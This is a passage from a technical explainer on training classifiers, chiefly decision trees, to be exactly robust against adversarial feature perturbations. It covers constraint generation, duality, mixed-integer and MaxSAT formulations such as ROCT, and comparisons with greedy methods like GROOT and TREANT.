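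For a fixed model, the smallest $r$ that satisfies every constraint is the loss under the worst alteration, so minimising $r$ over all models solves the min-max problem. This removes the maximum but requires one constraint for each altered version of the data, or about $10^{488}$ constraints for the hundred 20-field forms described earlier.

### Adding alterations as they are needed

Constraint generation avoids writing most of these constraints down. It keeps a short list of alterations, which at first may contain only the unaltered data, and repeats three steps:

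1. Solve the main problem: find the model with the smallest loss under the worst alteration on the list.
2. Solve the inner problem: find the alteration in the whole perturbation set that hurts this model most.
3. Stop if the two bounds explained below have met. Otherwise add the new alteration to the list.

The main problem leaves out most of the constraints, so its optimal value is a lower bound on the true one. The inner problem gives the worst-case loss of a particular model, which is an upper bound. When the bounds meet, the best model found so far is optimal. *Data-driven Prediction of Relevant Scenarios for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2022) notes that the lower bound never falls, because adding constraints cannot reduce the main problem's minimum. The newest model may be worse than an earlier one, so the method has to store the best one found.

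The loop always ends if the perturbation set is finite. If the worst alteration for the current model is already on the list, the main problem already includes its damage, so the bounds are equal. Otherwise, the alteration is added to the list, which can happen only a finite number of times.

### A worked example

Six records each have a single integer feature $x$. The records at 1, 2 and 3 have label 0, and those at 5, 6 and 7 have label 1. The model predicts 1 when $x$ is at least a whole-number threshold $t$. A shared budget allows up to two unit steps across the whole dataset, which gives 85 versions of the data, including the original.

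The list starts with the original data. The threshold $t=4$ classifies all six records correctly, so the lower bound is 0 errors. (Starting with $t=5$, which also makes no errors, would lead to the same result.) The worst alteration for $t=4$ moves one record from 3 to 4, which causes one error. The remaining step can't cause another, because every other record is at least two steps from being misclassified. The upper bound is therefore 1 error.

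With this alteration on the list, the solution to the main problem is $t=5$, which makes no errors on either version of the data, so the lower bound stays at 0. The solution to the inner problem then moves the record at 5 to 4, which again causes one error.

The list now has three versions of the data, and every threshold makes at least one error on one of them:

| Threshold | Errors on original data | Errors after 3 moves to 4 | Errors after 5 moves to 4 | Most errors on the list | True worst case |
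|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Lower and higher thresholds make at least two errors on the original data, so the lower bound rises to 1 and meets the upper bound. No threshold can classify more than five records correctly in the worst case, and $t=4$ achieves five, so it is optimal. The proof used only three of the 85 versions. Thresholds 3 and 6 have the same worst-case error as 4 over the versions on the list, but their true worst case is two errors. A solver might pick either of them in the last round, which is another reason to keep the best model whose worst case has already been found by solving the inner problem.

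A different choice in the first round would have ended the search sooner. Moving 3 to 4 leaves one step unused, which the attacker could have used to move 5 to 4 as well. This does no further damage to $t=4$, but it puts two records with different labels at the same value. No model of any kind can classify both correctly, so the lower bound would have reached 1 immediately. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, turn this observation into a general bound for attacks where the limit applies to each record separately. They pair up records that have different labels and can reach a common value, using each record at most once. Any model makes at least one error per pair, so the maximum number of pairs limits the accuracy that any training method could achieve.

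### Why old alterations have to stay on the list

Suppose a learner retrains only on the latest attack. It starts with $t=4$, and the attacker moves 3 to 4. Retraining on the altered data gives $t=5$. The attacker then starts again from the original data and moves 5 to 4, and retraining gives $t=4$ again. The learner alternates between 4 and 5 forever, each time making no errors on the data it has just trained on. Both thresholds are optimal here, but this procedure provides no way to verify that.

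In other cases, alternating between attacking and retraining does harm. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers whose features an attacker can shift by up to $\epsilon$. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, and $\epsilon=0.5$. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and 0.2, and retraining makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the averages to 0.8 and −0.8, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough such features, and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never settles and keeps relying on features that the attacker controls.

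Their proof assumes that the learner finds the best response to each attack before facing the next one. Adversarial training usually takes small steps from its previous parameters instead. This can dampen the swings, but Balcan and colleagues also observed non-convergence in experiments. Constraint generation cannot cycle in this way because each new model is optimised against all the earlier attacks at once.

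### How many rounds, and how exact each one must be

The argument that the loop ends gives no useful limit on how long the loop takes. Goerigk, Henke and colleagues (2025) write in *A fast approximate column-and-constraint generation method* that a handful of scenarios is enough in many applications, even when there are hundreds. Perturbation sets are vastly larger, and Justin and colleagues warn in their work on trees that a direct implementation may need a prohibitive number of constraints.

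If there are finitely many models, their number also limits the number of rounds. Once the list contains a model's worst alteration, the main problem no longer underestimates that model's loss, so the bounds meet if it selects that model again. This limit is small for a threshold but very large for a decision tree with many features.

Any permitted alteration gives a valid constraint, however the solver found it, so the inner problem does not need an exact solution in every round. A greedy or gradient-based attack can supply new alterations as long as it finds ones that do more damage than the main problem allows for. The solver needs an exact search only when the attack fails, to find an alteration that the attack missed or prove that none exists. Goerigk and colleagues describe several methods that save time in this way.

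Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, prove that alternating between optimisation and worst-case analysis converges to a robust optimum if the worst-case analysis is exact. This guarantee no longer holds without an exact search at the end. They report that the method seems to work very well in practice with approximate analysis, subject to the errors in that analysis.

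Stopping the solver early on the main problem carries a different risk. *An inexact column-and-constraint generation method to solve two-stage robust optimization problems* (2022) points out that the value of the resulting solution may not be a valid lower bound. The valid bound is then the one the solver has proved for the main problem, not the loss of the model it has found.

### One branch-and-bound tree instead of many

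When the model contains yes-or-no decisions, each main problem is a mixed-integer problem. Solving it from scratch in every round wastes work because the solver rebuilds nearly the same search tree.

A better implementation builds a single branch-and-bound tree. Whenever the solver reaches a candidate with whole-number values, it solves the inner problem for that candidate. If the main problem's value for the candidate's loss is too small, the solver adds the violated constraint and continues. The constraint is valid for all models, so it applies to every part of the tree that the solver has not yet discarded. In the example, the solver would correct the loss for $t=4$ from 0 to 1, do the same for $t=5$, and then discard all remaining branches because none could have a loss below 1. According to Justin and colleagues' tutorial on mixed-integer optimisation, this can be orders of magnitude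 faster than re-solving the main problem.

### Adding variables along with constraints

Some losses are hard to express using only the model's parameters. For example, to count the altered records that a decision tree classifies correctly, a solver may need extra variables that trace each record's path through the tree. These paths depend on the alteration, so the same path variables cannot be used for every alteration.

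The same difficulty arises in planning. A company decides where to build warehouses before it knows the demand, and plans the deliveries afterwards. If $\theta$ is the early decision, $u$ the demand and $v$ the later decision, the problem has three layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ \min_{v\in V(\theta,u)}\ g(\theta,u,v).$$

Here $g$ is the cost and $V(\theta,u)$ contains the later decisions that are still possible. Zeng and Zhao (2013), in *Solving two-stage robust optimization problems using a column-and-constraint generation method*, give each $u$ on the list its own copy $v^u$ of the later decisions. The main problem becomes

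$$\min_{\theta,\,r,\,v}\ r\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g(\theta,u,v^u)\le r,\quad v^u\in V(\theta,u)\quad\text{for every } u \text{ on the list}.$$

Each round adds new variables (columns in the problem's matrix) as well as new constraints. Goerigk and colleagues trace an early version of the method to a 2008 paper on stock levels, but the name comes from Zeng and Zhao. An earlier version of their paper, *Solving Two-stage Robust Optimization Problems by A Constraint-and-Column Generation Method*, reports that the method solved a location and transport problem an order of magnitude faster than older methods that add only constraints.

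The main problem can grow quickly as alterations are added. In the formulation Justin and colleagues use for trees, a tree of depth three has 30 path variables per record, so with 1,000 records each new alteration would add 30,000 variables. Lefebvre, Schmidt and Thürauf (2023), in *Column Generation in Column-and-Constraint Generation for Adjustable Robust Optimization*, note that the method scales well when the later decisions are continuous, but whole-number decisions rapidly lead to very large mixed-integer problems.

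Justin and colleagues use a different method for decision trees, because finding the best tree is hard and column-and-constraint generation would repeat that search in every round. They treat each record as one unit of flow that travels down the tree and reaches an exit only if the prediction is right. The dual of this flow problem is a minimisation, so it can be combined with the attacker's problem, which is to minimise the number of correct predictions. The combined problem yields constraints that involve only the decision tree's variables, and the solver can add them during a single branch-and-bound search.

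### Removing the inner problem altogether

For some models, the inner problem is easy enough to replace with a formula or a short list of constraints, so training doesn't need to alternate between attacker and learner. Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier is the simplest case. The worst shift lowers a record's margin by exactly $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$. Subtracting this amount from every margin turns robust training into an ordinary minimisation.

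The linear classifier with at most $k$ flipped answers is nearly as simple. Let $m_i$ be the margin of record $i$, and $a_{if}$ the damage from flipping its answer $f$. Both are linear in the classifier's weights. The dual from the section on hardness gives the total damage of the worst $k$ flips as a minimum over new variables $t_i$ and $s_{if}$, so training with the logistic loss becomes

$$\min_{w,b,t,s}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1+e^{-m_i+k\,t_i+\sum_f s_{if}}\Big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad t_i+s_{if}\ge a_{if},\quad t_i,s_{if}\ge0.$$

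With 1,000 records, 20 yes-or-no questions and $k=3$, each record has 1,351 versions. Listing them all would take about 1.35 million constraints, whereas the dual uses 20,000 constraints and 21,000 new nonnegative variables.

This dual is no longer exact when each alteration uses up a set amount of the budget. In the earlier example of Model A, the budget was 3, and two alterations that would add 5 and 4 to the loss each used 2. Dynamic programming avoids the error by going through the entries one at a time and storing, for each entry and each amount of the budget used, only the greatest damage possible so far.

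These stored results form a network. Each node stands for a number of entries considered and an amount of the budget used, and each arrow stands for a decision to alter the next entry or leave it alone. An arrow's length is the damage from that decision. For Model A, the arrows from the start lead to "one entry, 0 used" with length 0 and to "one entry, 2 used" with length 5. From "0 used", altering the second entry adds 4. From "2 used", the attacker can only leave the second entry alone, because altering it would bring the total used to 4, which exceeds the budget. The longest path has length 5, which is the true worst case.

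Finding the longest path through a network without loops is a linear programme, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear and its variables may take fractional values. The fractions do no harm here, because some whole path is always among the best solutions. The dual is therefore exact:

$$\text{length of the longest path}\;=\;\min_{\mu}\,\big\{\,\mu_{\text{end}}-\mu_{\text{start}}:\ \mu_b-\mu_a\ge d_{ab}\ \text{for every arrow } a\to b\,\big\}.$$

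Here $d_{ab}$ is the length of the arrow from $a$ to $b$, and $\mu$ assigns a number to each node. If the damages are linear in the model's weights, we can choose the weights and the $\mu$ values together during training. Sun and colleagues use a version of this for logistic regression. The size of the network depends on how many different totals the prices can produce. Rounding prices to whole numbers shrinks the network because many totals then coincide, but the solution is exact only for the rounded prices.

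Models with few distinct outcomes allow another shortcut. A decision tree of depth two has at most four leaves (the end points where it predicts a label), however many alterations there are. Vos and Verwer use this for attackers who may move each feature of each record within a fixed range. A record counts as an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong label:

$$\max_{u_i\in U_i}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+u_i)\neq y_i\big]\;=\;\max_{\text{reachable leaves } l}\ \mathbf{1}\big[c_l\neq y_i\big],$$

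where $c_l$ is the label at leaf $l$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a threshold and one permitted step per record, it is enough to check $x_i-1$ and $x_i+1$. The solver can include these checks when it chooses the tree, which leaves a single minimisation.

### What the proof covers

If a solver runs out of time, it can still return a model, a bound and a gap. Suppose it stops on a dataset of 1,000 records with a tree that makes 120 errors under its worst alteration and a lower bound of 90 errors. The tree's worst-case accuracy on these records is exactly 88%, because the solver has solved the inner problem for that tree. The bound proves that no tree of the permitted size can exceed 91% worst-case accuracy. The gap of 30 errors means that a better tree may exist, but the 88% guarantee holds either way.

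A model can be good even when the gap is large. After the first round of the threshold example, the solver had $t=4$ with one error and a lower bound of zero, so the gap was 100% of the best result. But $t=4$ was already optimal, and the remaining rounds only proved it. Justin and colleagues note in their tutorial that modern solvers typically find good solutions within seconds. A user who doesn't need a complete proof can set a target gap in advance, which the method of Goerigk and colleagues uses to stop work on both the main and the inner problem earlier.

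Even a gap of zero proves optimality only for the training data, the chosen perturbation set, the loss and the type of model. In the threshold example, a budget of three steps instead of two lets the attacker move 3 to 4 and 2 to 4, so $t=4$ makes two errors. New records can also break ties between models. For example, $t=4$ would correctly classify a seventh record at 4 with label 1, but $t=5$ would not. According to Justin and colleagues, an ordinary optimal tree trained on enough data will probably perform as expected in use, as long as the new data come from the same distribution. Robust training relaxes that condition only for shifts in the perturbation set.

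## Can a decision tree be trained exactly against an attacker?

Small decision trees can be trained exactly against an attacker. A solver can find the tree that makes the fewest errors under attack and prove that no other tree of the same depth does better. Depth is the largest number of questions on any path from the top of the tree to a leaf. Most robust trees are instead trained with greedy methods, which often take seconds but don't show how close their trees are to the best ones. Comparing greedy trees with exact ones shows how much accuracy the greedy methods lose.

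### How greedy learners choose a split

Ordinary tree learners build a tree one question at a time. They try every feature and threshold, keep the split that separates the labels best, and repeat the process on both sides. A common measure is Gini impurity. For a group with $N_0$ records labelled 0 and $N_1$ labelled 1, it is

$$G=1-\Big(\frac{N_0}{N_0+N_1}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{N_1}{N_0+N_1}\Big)^2.$$

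A group's impurity is 0 if all its labels are the same and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. The learner chooses the split with the lowest average impurity, weighted by the number of records on each side.

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) replaced the ordinary score of a split with its worst score under attack. If an attacker can move each feature by up to $\epsilon$, only records within $\epsilon$ of the threshold can change sides. In one ten-point example, the ordinary split classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can make every prediction wrong. A split on the other feature classifies seven correctly whatever the attacker does.

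If 30 records lie near a threshold, the attacker has about a billion ways to distribute them between the two sides. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four: leave the records where they are, send them all left, send them all right, or move each one to the opposite side.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) object in *TREANT* that the worst case may not be among these four. For each record that the attacker can move across the split, their method counts the larger of the two possible losses, and it chooses the predictions on both sides to minimise the total. It also handles attackers who change their choices as the tree grows. In an example with seven records, the loss under attack was 3.7 after one split, but a second split raised it to 3.75 because leaving one record alone now did more damage than moving it. TREANT adds constraints that keep the attacker's earlier choice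 the most damaging one, and with these the second split lowered the loss to 3.

TREANT is slow because it runs a numerical solver for each split. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found a formula that gives the worst-case Gini impurity directly. In the simplest case, only records with label 1 can move. Let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be the numbers of records with each label that are certain to go left, $R_0$ and $R_1$ the numbers certain to go right, and $I$ the number of movable records. The attacker does most damage by sending

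$$x=\frac{L_0(R_1+I)-L_1R_0}{L_0+R_0}$$

of the movable records left, rounded to a whole number and kept between 0 and $I$. This makes the mix of labels on the two sides as similar as possible. With $L_0=R_0=4$, $L_1=1$, $R_1=3$ and $I=6$, the attacker sends four records left and two right. Each side then has four records with label 0 and five with label 1, so the split separates nothing.

Their method, GROOT, takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps for $n$ records, like an ordinary tree learner. On 14 datasets, with an attacker who could move every feature by a tenth of its range, GROOT and TREANT both reached an average worst-case accuracy of about 77%. The heuristic of Chen and colleagues reached 75% and ordinary trees 56%. These accuracies are exact, because every leaf that a record can reach in a single tree is easy to check. GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT.

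### When every first split looks useless

Greedy methods judge a split by what it achieves immediately. Suppose equally many records lie close to each of four points:

| | Feature 1 near 0.25 | Feature 1 near 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 near 0.75 | label 1 | label 0 |
| Feature 2 near 0.25 | label 0 | label 1 |

This pattern is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". Splitting either feature at 0.5 leaves an even mix of labels on both sides, so the impurity stays at 0.5. A greedy learner therefore has no basis for choosing this split. But a tree that splits feature 1 at 0.5 and then feature 2 at 0.5 on each side classifies every record correctly, even if an attacker can move each feature by 0.1.

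Vos and Verwer ran GROOT and TREANT on XOR-shaped data with this attack radius, and neither found a good tree. Their exact method, ROCT (Robust Optimal Classification Trees), found one that fits the data perfectly. Ordinary greedy learners have the same weakness as GROOT and TREANT. The example proves that a greedy tree can be arbitrarily bad, but real data are rarely so symmetrical, so it does not prove that this happens often.

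### Choosing the whole tree at once

ROCT chooses all the questions and labels together. It uses the rule from the previous section: a record counts as an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong label. The attacker may lower feature $f$ of each record by up to $\Delta_f^-$ and raise it by up to $\Delta_f^+$. The solver works with these variables, each of which is 0 or 1:

| Variable | Meaning if it is 1 |
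|---|---|
| $a_{fm}$ | node $m$ tests feature $f$ |
| $b_{vm}$ | a record with the value $v$ goes right at node $m$ |
| $s_{im0}$ | record $i$ can go left at node $m$ |
| $s_{im1}$ | record $i$ can go right at node $m$ |
| $c_t$ | leaf $t$ predicts label 1 |
| $e_i$ | the attacker can make the tree misclassify record $i$ |

Each node tests exactly one feature, so $\sum_f a_{fm}=1$. If the value $v$ goes right, all larger values do too, so $b_{vm}=1$ implies $b_{v'm}=1$ for every $v'>v$. To find out where a record can go, the solver looks at the ends of its permitted range, $v^-=x_{if}-\Delta_f^-$ and $v^+=x_{if}+\Delta_f^+$:

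$$a_{fm}=1\ \text{and}\ b_{v^-m}=0\ \Rightarrow\ s_{im0}=1,\qquad a_{fm}=1\ \text{and}\ b_{v^+m}=1\ \Rightarrow\ s_{im1}=1.$$

If the threshold lies inside the range, the record can go both ways. The last rule applies to every record and every leaf:

$$\text{record } i \text{ can take every branch on the path to } t,\ \text{and } c_t\neq y_i\ \Rightarrow\ e_i=1.$$

The solver then minimises $\sum_i e_i$. These rules can force $s$ and $e$ variables to be 1 but never 0, so a solver could mark a branch as reachable when it is not. That can only add errors, and minimising the sum removes any false ones. The attacker's choice needs no separate maximisation because the rules already cover every leaf that the attacker could choose.

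Vos and Verwer wrote the problem for two kinds of solver. For mixed-integer optimisation, the rules become linear inequalities. In a tree of depth two, for instance, the last rule can be written as

$$e_i\ \ge\ s+s'+[c_t\neq y_i]-2,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the record's variables for the two branches on the path to $t$. The bracket stands for $c_t$ if the record has label 0 and for $1-c_t$ if it has label 1. The right side reaches 1 only if both branches are open and the label is wrong. This version can also replace the variables $b_{vm}$ with a single real-valued threshold for each node. The number of constraints then grows with $2^d n$ for a tree of depth $d$, whereas with separate threshold variables it grows with $2^d n$ times the number of features.

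The other version uses maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, in which a solver must satisfy all hard logical conditions and as many soft ones as possible. The rules above are hard conditions, and each record adds a soft condition that $e_i$ is 0. All variables must be true or false, so this version cannot use real-valued thresholds. Vos and Verwer tried two MaxSAT algorithms. LSU starts with a poor tree and improves it, so a user can stop it at any time and keep the best tree so far. RC2 starts by requiring zero errors and gradually relaxes the soft conditions until a tree exists, so it has no tree to return before it finishes.

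### Three records

The paper's example has three records with two features each: $A=(0.2,0.2)$, $B=(0.5,0.8)$ and $C=(0.8,0.3)$. $B$ and $C$ have the same label, and $A$ has the other. The attacker can move each feature by up to 0.2 in either direction. The ends of the three records' ranges for feature 1 give six candidate values: 0.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0.

Suppose the tree has a single node that tests feature 1, and the solver sets the six $b$ variables to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Values up to 0.4 then go left and values of 0.6 or more go right. The left leaf predicts $A$'s label and the right leaf predicts $C$'s.

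| Record | Range of feature 1 | Can go left | Can go right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.0 to 0.4 | yes | no | 0 |
| $B$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | yes | yes | 1 |
| $C$ | 0.6 to 1.0 | no | yes | 0 |

$B$ counts as an error because the attacker can move it to the left leaf, even though the tree classifies it correctly without an attack. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same result, and as a final step ROCT places the threshold in the middle of such a gap.

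No tree with a single split can avoid an error here, but a tree of depth two can. It first splits feature 2 at 0.55, which always sends $B$ right and the other two left. It then splits feature 1 at 0.5, which separates $A$ from $C$.

Checking each node separately works because the attacker can move all the features at once. If the attacker could change only one field, a record might be able to go left at one node or right at the next, but not both. ROCT's rules would then count leaves that the record cannot reach. One-hot categories cause a similar problem, because limits that allow a change from "shelter" to "street" also allow a row that contains both. In such cases ROCT is exact only for a larger perturbation set than the trainer intended. Justin and colleagues use a budget shared by the whole dataset, which also links the records and needs a different method.

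### The best that any classifier could do

The accuracy bound of Vos and Verwer from the previous section counts pairs of records that conflict, meaning that they have different labels and the attacker can make them identical. If the maximum matching, the largest set of such pairs in which no record appears twice, has $M$ pairs, then

$$\text{worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ 1-\frac{M}{n}.$$

This bound is as tight as possible. Only records with different labels can conflict, so a theorem by Dénes Kőnig guarantees that removing some set of $M$ records leaves no conflicts. A classifier of unlimited complexity could get all the remaining records right, so $M$ is the smallest number of errors possible on the given data, though a shallow tree may make more.

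The bound depends only on which examples conflict, so it also works for discrete alterations. In the ten-person example, one answer per person can flip, so two people with different labels conflict if their answers differ in at most two places. The ninth person said yes only to the first question, so they conflict with the four who said no to everything. The tenth said yes only to the other two, so they conflict with the four who said yes to everything. The maximum matching has two pairs, and removing the ninth and tenth people removes every conflict. No classifier can therefore be right about more than eight people, and Rule B achieves this limit. If two answers per person can flip, the matching has five pairs, so the limit is again five people.

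Calculating the bound for different attack radii shows which radii make a useful test. With all features scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 creates no conflicts in the cylinder-bands dataset. In a dataset about blood donors, the same radius creates so many conflicts that no classifier can do better than always predicting the more common label.

In their comparison of 14 datasets, Vos and Verwer used a radius of 0.1 for both of these. All four methods, including ordinary trees, scored between 76% and 77% on the blood data, where 76% of the records have the more common label. They attributed the similar scores to features whose values lie far apart. The bound suggests instead that the attack was too strong for any method to do much better than the others.

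The ROCT experiments use three radii for each dataset, at which the matching bound has fallen 25%, 50% and 75% of the way towards the share of the more common label. These radii range from 0.01 for the blood data to 0.45 for two other datasets. An attacker who can move every feature by almost half its range may be unrealistic, so the radii are better for comparing methods than for estimating danger. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) instead uses the radius at which an ordinary random forest (an ensemble of trees) loses about 10% of its accuracy. This radius depends on the forest, unlike the matching bound, which depends only on the data.

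### What exact training gained

Vos and Verwer compared the methods on eight datasets with 277 to 6,497 records, using the three radii for each. They gave every method 30 minutes per fit on one processor core and chose tree depth by cross-validation. The accuracies are for held-back test records. "Warm start" means that the solver began with GROOT's tree. A tie counts as a best result for each tied method.

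| Method | Mean worst-case accuracy | Best result, out of 24 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 38.8% | 0 |
| TREANT | 69.2% | 7 |
| ROCT, mixed-integer, separate threshold variables | 71.4% | 10 |
| ROCT, mixed-integer, real-valued thresholds | 72.0% | 12 |
| ROCT, MaxSAT (RC2) | 72.4% | 10 |
| GROOT | 72.6% | 16 |
| ROCT, mixed-integer, separate threshold variables, warm start | 72.6% | 16 |
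| ROCT, MaxSAT (LSU) | 72.9% | 13 |
| ROCT, mixed-integer, real-valued thresholds, warm start | 73.5% | 17 |

Robust training of any kind made a large difference, but exact training added little. The best version of ROCT beat GROOT by 0.9 percentage points on average, and each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Of the 24 tests, it did better than GROOT in six, worse in three and equally well in 15. More than two-fifths of its average lead comes from one test on the smallest dataset, where it classified about six more records correctly than GROOT.

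Some ties occurred because no method learned anything useful. On a diabetes dataset, GROOT and the ROCT versions with published individual scores all scored 64.9% at every radius, which is roughly the share of examples with the more common label.

The scores also depend on the time limit. TREANT, GROOT and RC2 cannot return an unfinished tree, so a run that timed out counted as a constant prediction. Vos and Verwer attribute TREANT's low score to this. The mixed-integer versions without a warm start did worse than GROOT, although they could in principle find the best tree. For trees of depth three, they needed about 1,000 seconds to match LSU's results on the training data. With a warm start, the version with real-valued thresholds needed about 10 seconds and the other about 100.

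Vos and Verwer ran LSU for up to two hours to find out how far greedy trees were from the best possible ones in worst-case accuracy on the training data. GROOT was within 5% of the optimum in most cases and reached at least 92% of it in all but one, where it reached about 87%. If the best tree has a worst-case accuracy of 75%, a tree that reaches 92% of the optimum has 69%, and that loss can still matter in a particular application.

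The solver could prove optimality only up to depth two for most datasets, and up to depth four for some. It is therefore mostly unknown how close to optimal greedy methods are on deeper trees. In some cases, however, trees of depth one or two already reached the matching bound, so no deeper tree could have done better.

For someone who only needs a robust tree, these results favour GROOT, which usually gives nearly the same accuracy in much less time. Exact training was needed to show that GROOT is good enough, because earlier studies had compared greedy methods only with one another, and those methods could all have been far from the optimum. Exact training is also the safer choice for data like the XOR pattern, where GROOT fails completely and without warning. Vos and Verwer expect ROCT to be an improvement for datasets of up to a few thousand records and tens of features.

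### Faster exact methods

The fastest exact methods for ordinary trees use dynamic programming. After choosing the first question, they find the best left and right subtrees separately, and reuse these results whenever the same group of records comes up again. Under attack, the best right subtree depends on the left one. If the attacker can send a record to either subtree and the left one misclassifies it, the record already counts as an error, so the right subtree can misclassify it too without adding to the total.

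*Optimal Robust Decision Trees* (Bien, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapted dynamic programming for yes-or-no features. For each subtree, the method calculates the smallest and largest number of errors that the subtree could add to the whole tree. It discards a subtree only if its smallest number is at least as high as another subtree's largest. It also calculates the number of errors without fixing the leaf labels, as a maximum flow through a network. This amounts to the matching bound for a fixed set of questions, where two records with different labels conflict if they can reach the same leaf. A tree of depth two has four leaves and therefore 16 possible labellings, and in an exhaustive search the flow calculation was about 16 times faster than trying every labelling.

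On many variations of 18 datasets, with 100 to 1,000 records each, the method solved every problem of depth one or two within five minutes and most problems of depth three. Most runs at depth four reached the time limit. Bien did not compare the method with ROCT because the two make different assumptions about the data and the attacker.

RobTree is a direct competitor to ROCT. Demirören (2025), in *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees*, developed it in another Delft thesis, with Vos as one of the supervisors. It solves the same problem as ROCT by branch-and-bound, without a general-purpose solver, and uses several properties of robust trees to shorten the search:

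- Only the upper ends of the records' ranges need to be candidate thresholds, plus one value below all the records. Any other threshold can move down to the nearest such value without letting more records go both ways. In the three-record example, this leaves 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on feature 1, where ROCT considers six values.
- Moving a threshold up to the next candidate can remove at most one error. If the best tree so far makes 15 errors and a certain threshold leads to at least 20, the next five thresholds cannot give a better tree.
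- To test a whole range of thresholds for the first question, RobTree ignores the records inside that range and solves the two sides separately. The total is a lower bound on the errors, and if it is too high, the search skips the whole range.

At depth two, RobTree was up to about a hundred times faster than ROCT. Demirören describes how to extend RobTree to depth three but did not implement the extension, so the limit on depth remains.

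Greedy methods have also improved. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (2022) introduced FPRDT, which takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps, and lists ROCT's running time as exponential in the number of records. FPRDT chooses splits that directly reduce the number of errors under attack, but on XOR-shaped data, no single split reduces them. *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests* (2024) describes an evolutionary alternative, CoEvoRDT, which keeps a population of trees and a population of alterations, and lets the trees adapt to the alterations. It can change a whole tree at once, but doesn't prove that the result is optimal.

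For larger datasets, greedy methods are still the practical choice. Gerlach and colleagues trained ensembles on up to 10,000 records and found that forests built with GROOT or Chen and colleagues' heuristic gave the best accuracy for their training time. On the three largest datasets, TREANT mostly failed to finish within the 48-hour limit for training, tuning and checking the models.

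## Can a decision tree be trained for the worst shift of a whole dataset?

ROCT and RobTree limit the attacker's changes to each record separately. Justin and colleagues developed an exact method for distribution shifts, such as those caused by rewording a survey, in which all records share a single budget. *Interpretable, Fair, and Robust Machine Learning for Social Impact*, a research summary from the same group, explains that the method arose from work on a risk assessment tool based on a self-reported survey. While the group was improving the tool, its social scientists were changing the wording, length and order of the questions, and when, where and how people answer them.

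The features are whole numbers or categories, and the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}$ is the one with prices and a dataset-wide budget described earlier. The aim is to find the tree of limited depth that classifies the most records correctly after the worst shift:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+u_i)=y_i\big].$$

ROCT's leaf-by-leaf shortcut does not work here, because whether one record can reach a wrong leaf depends on how much of the shared budget goes to the other records.

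### One unit of flow for each record

A solver for mixed-integer problems needs linear expressions, and the number of correct predictions is not linear in the choice of tree. Justin and colleagues therefore express each prediction as a flow through a network. Each record's network has a source, the nodes of the tree and a sink. One unit can flow from the source to the root. From a node that tests a feature, it can flow only to the side where the altered record belongs. From a node that predicts a label, it can flow to the sink only if the label is right. The maximum flow is 1 if the tree classifies the altered record correctly and 0 otherwise.

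In a small invented tree, the first node tests whether a person had more than one hospital visit last year. If not, the tree predicts "not at risk". If so, a second node tests whether they spent more than two nights outside last week, and the tree predicts "at risk" if they did and "not at risk" if they didn't. An at-risk person with two visits and three nights outside goes right at both nodes and reaches the correct label, so one unit of flow arrives at the sink. If the number of nights falls to two, the person ends up at a "not at risk" leaf, whose link to the sink is closed for them, so the flow is 0.

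Adding up the flows gives a three-layer problem in which the trainer chooses the tree, the opponent chooses the shift, and a final maximisation finds the flows. The last layer makes the count linear but adds no real decision, because the tree and the shift already determine every record's path.

### From flows to cuts

Duality removes the third layer. A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the source from the sink, and its capacity is the total flow that those links can carry. The maximum flow always equals the smallest capacity of any cut. Finding the smallest cut is a minimisation, and so is the opponent's choice of shift, so the two merge:

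$$\max_{\theta,\,T}\ T\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad T\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{cap}_i(q_i;\theta,u_i)\quad\text{for every } u\in\mathcal{U}\text{ and all cuts } q_1,\dots,q_n.$$

Here $T$ is the number of records that remain correct, and $\mathrm{cap}_i$ is the capacity of cut $q_i$ in record $i$'s network. Duality usually fails for discrete perturbation sets, but this step keeps the shift discrete and applies duality only to the flows, where it is exact.

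For a fixed shift and fixed cuts, the capacities are linear in the variables that describe the tree. Let $b_{mfs}$ be 1 if node $m$ asks whether feature $f$ is greater than $s$, and let $w_m$ be 1 if node $m$ predicts "at risk". Number the root 1, its right child 3, and the left child of node 3 as 6. After the shift, the person in the example has the record $x'=(2,2)$ and passes through nodes 1, 3 and 6. Cutting every link that leaves this path limits the person's contribution to $T$ to

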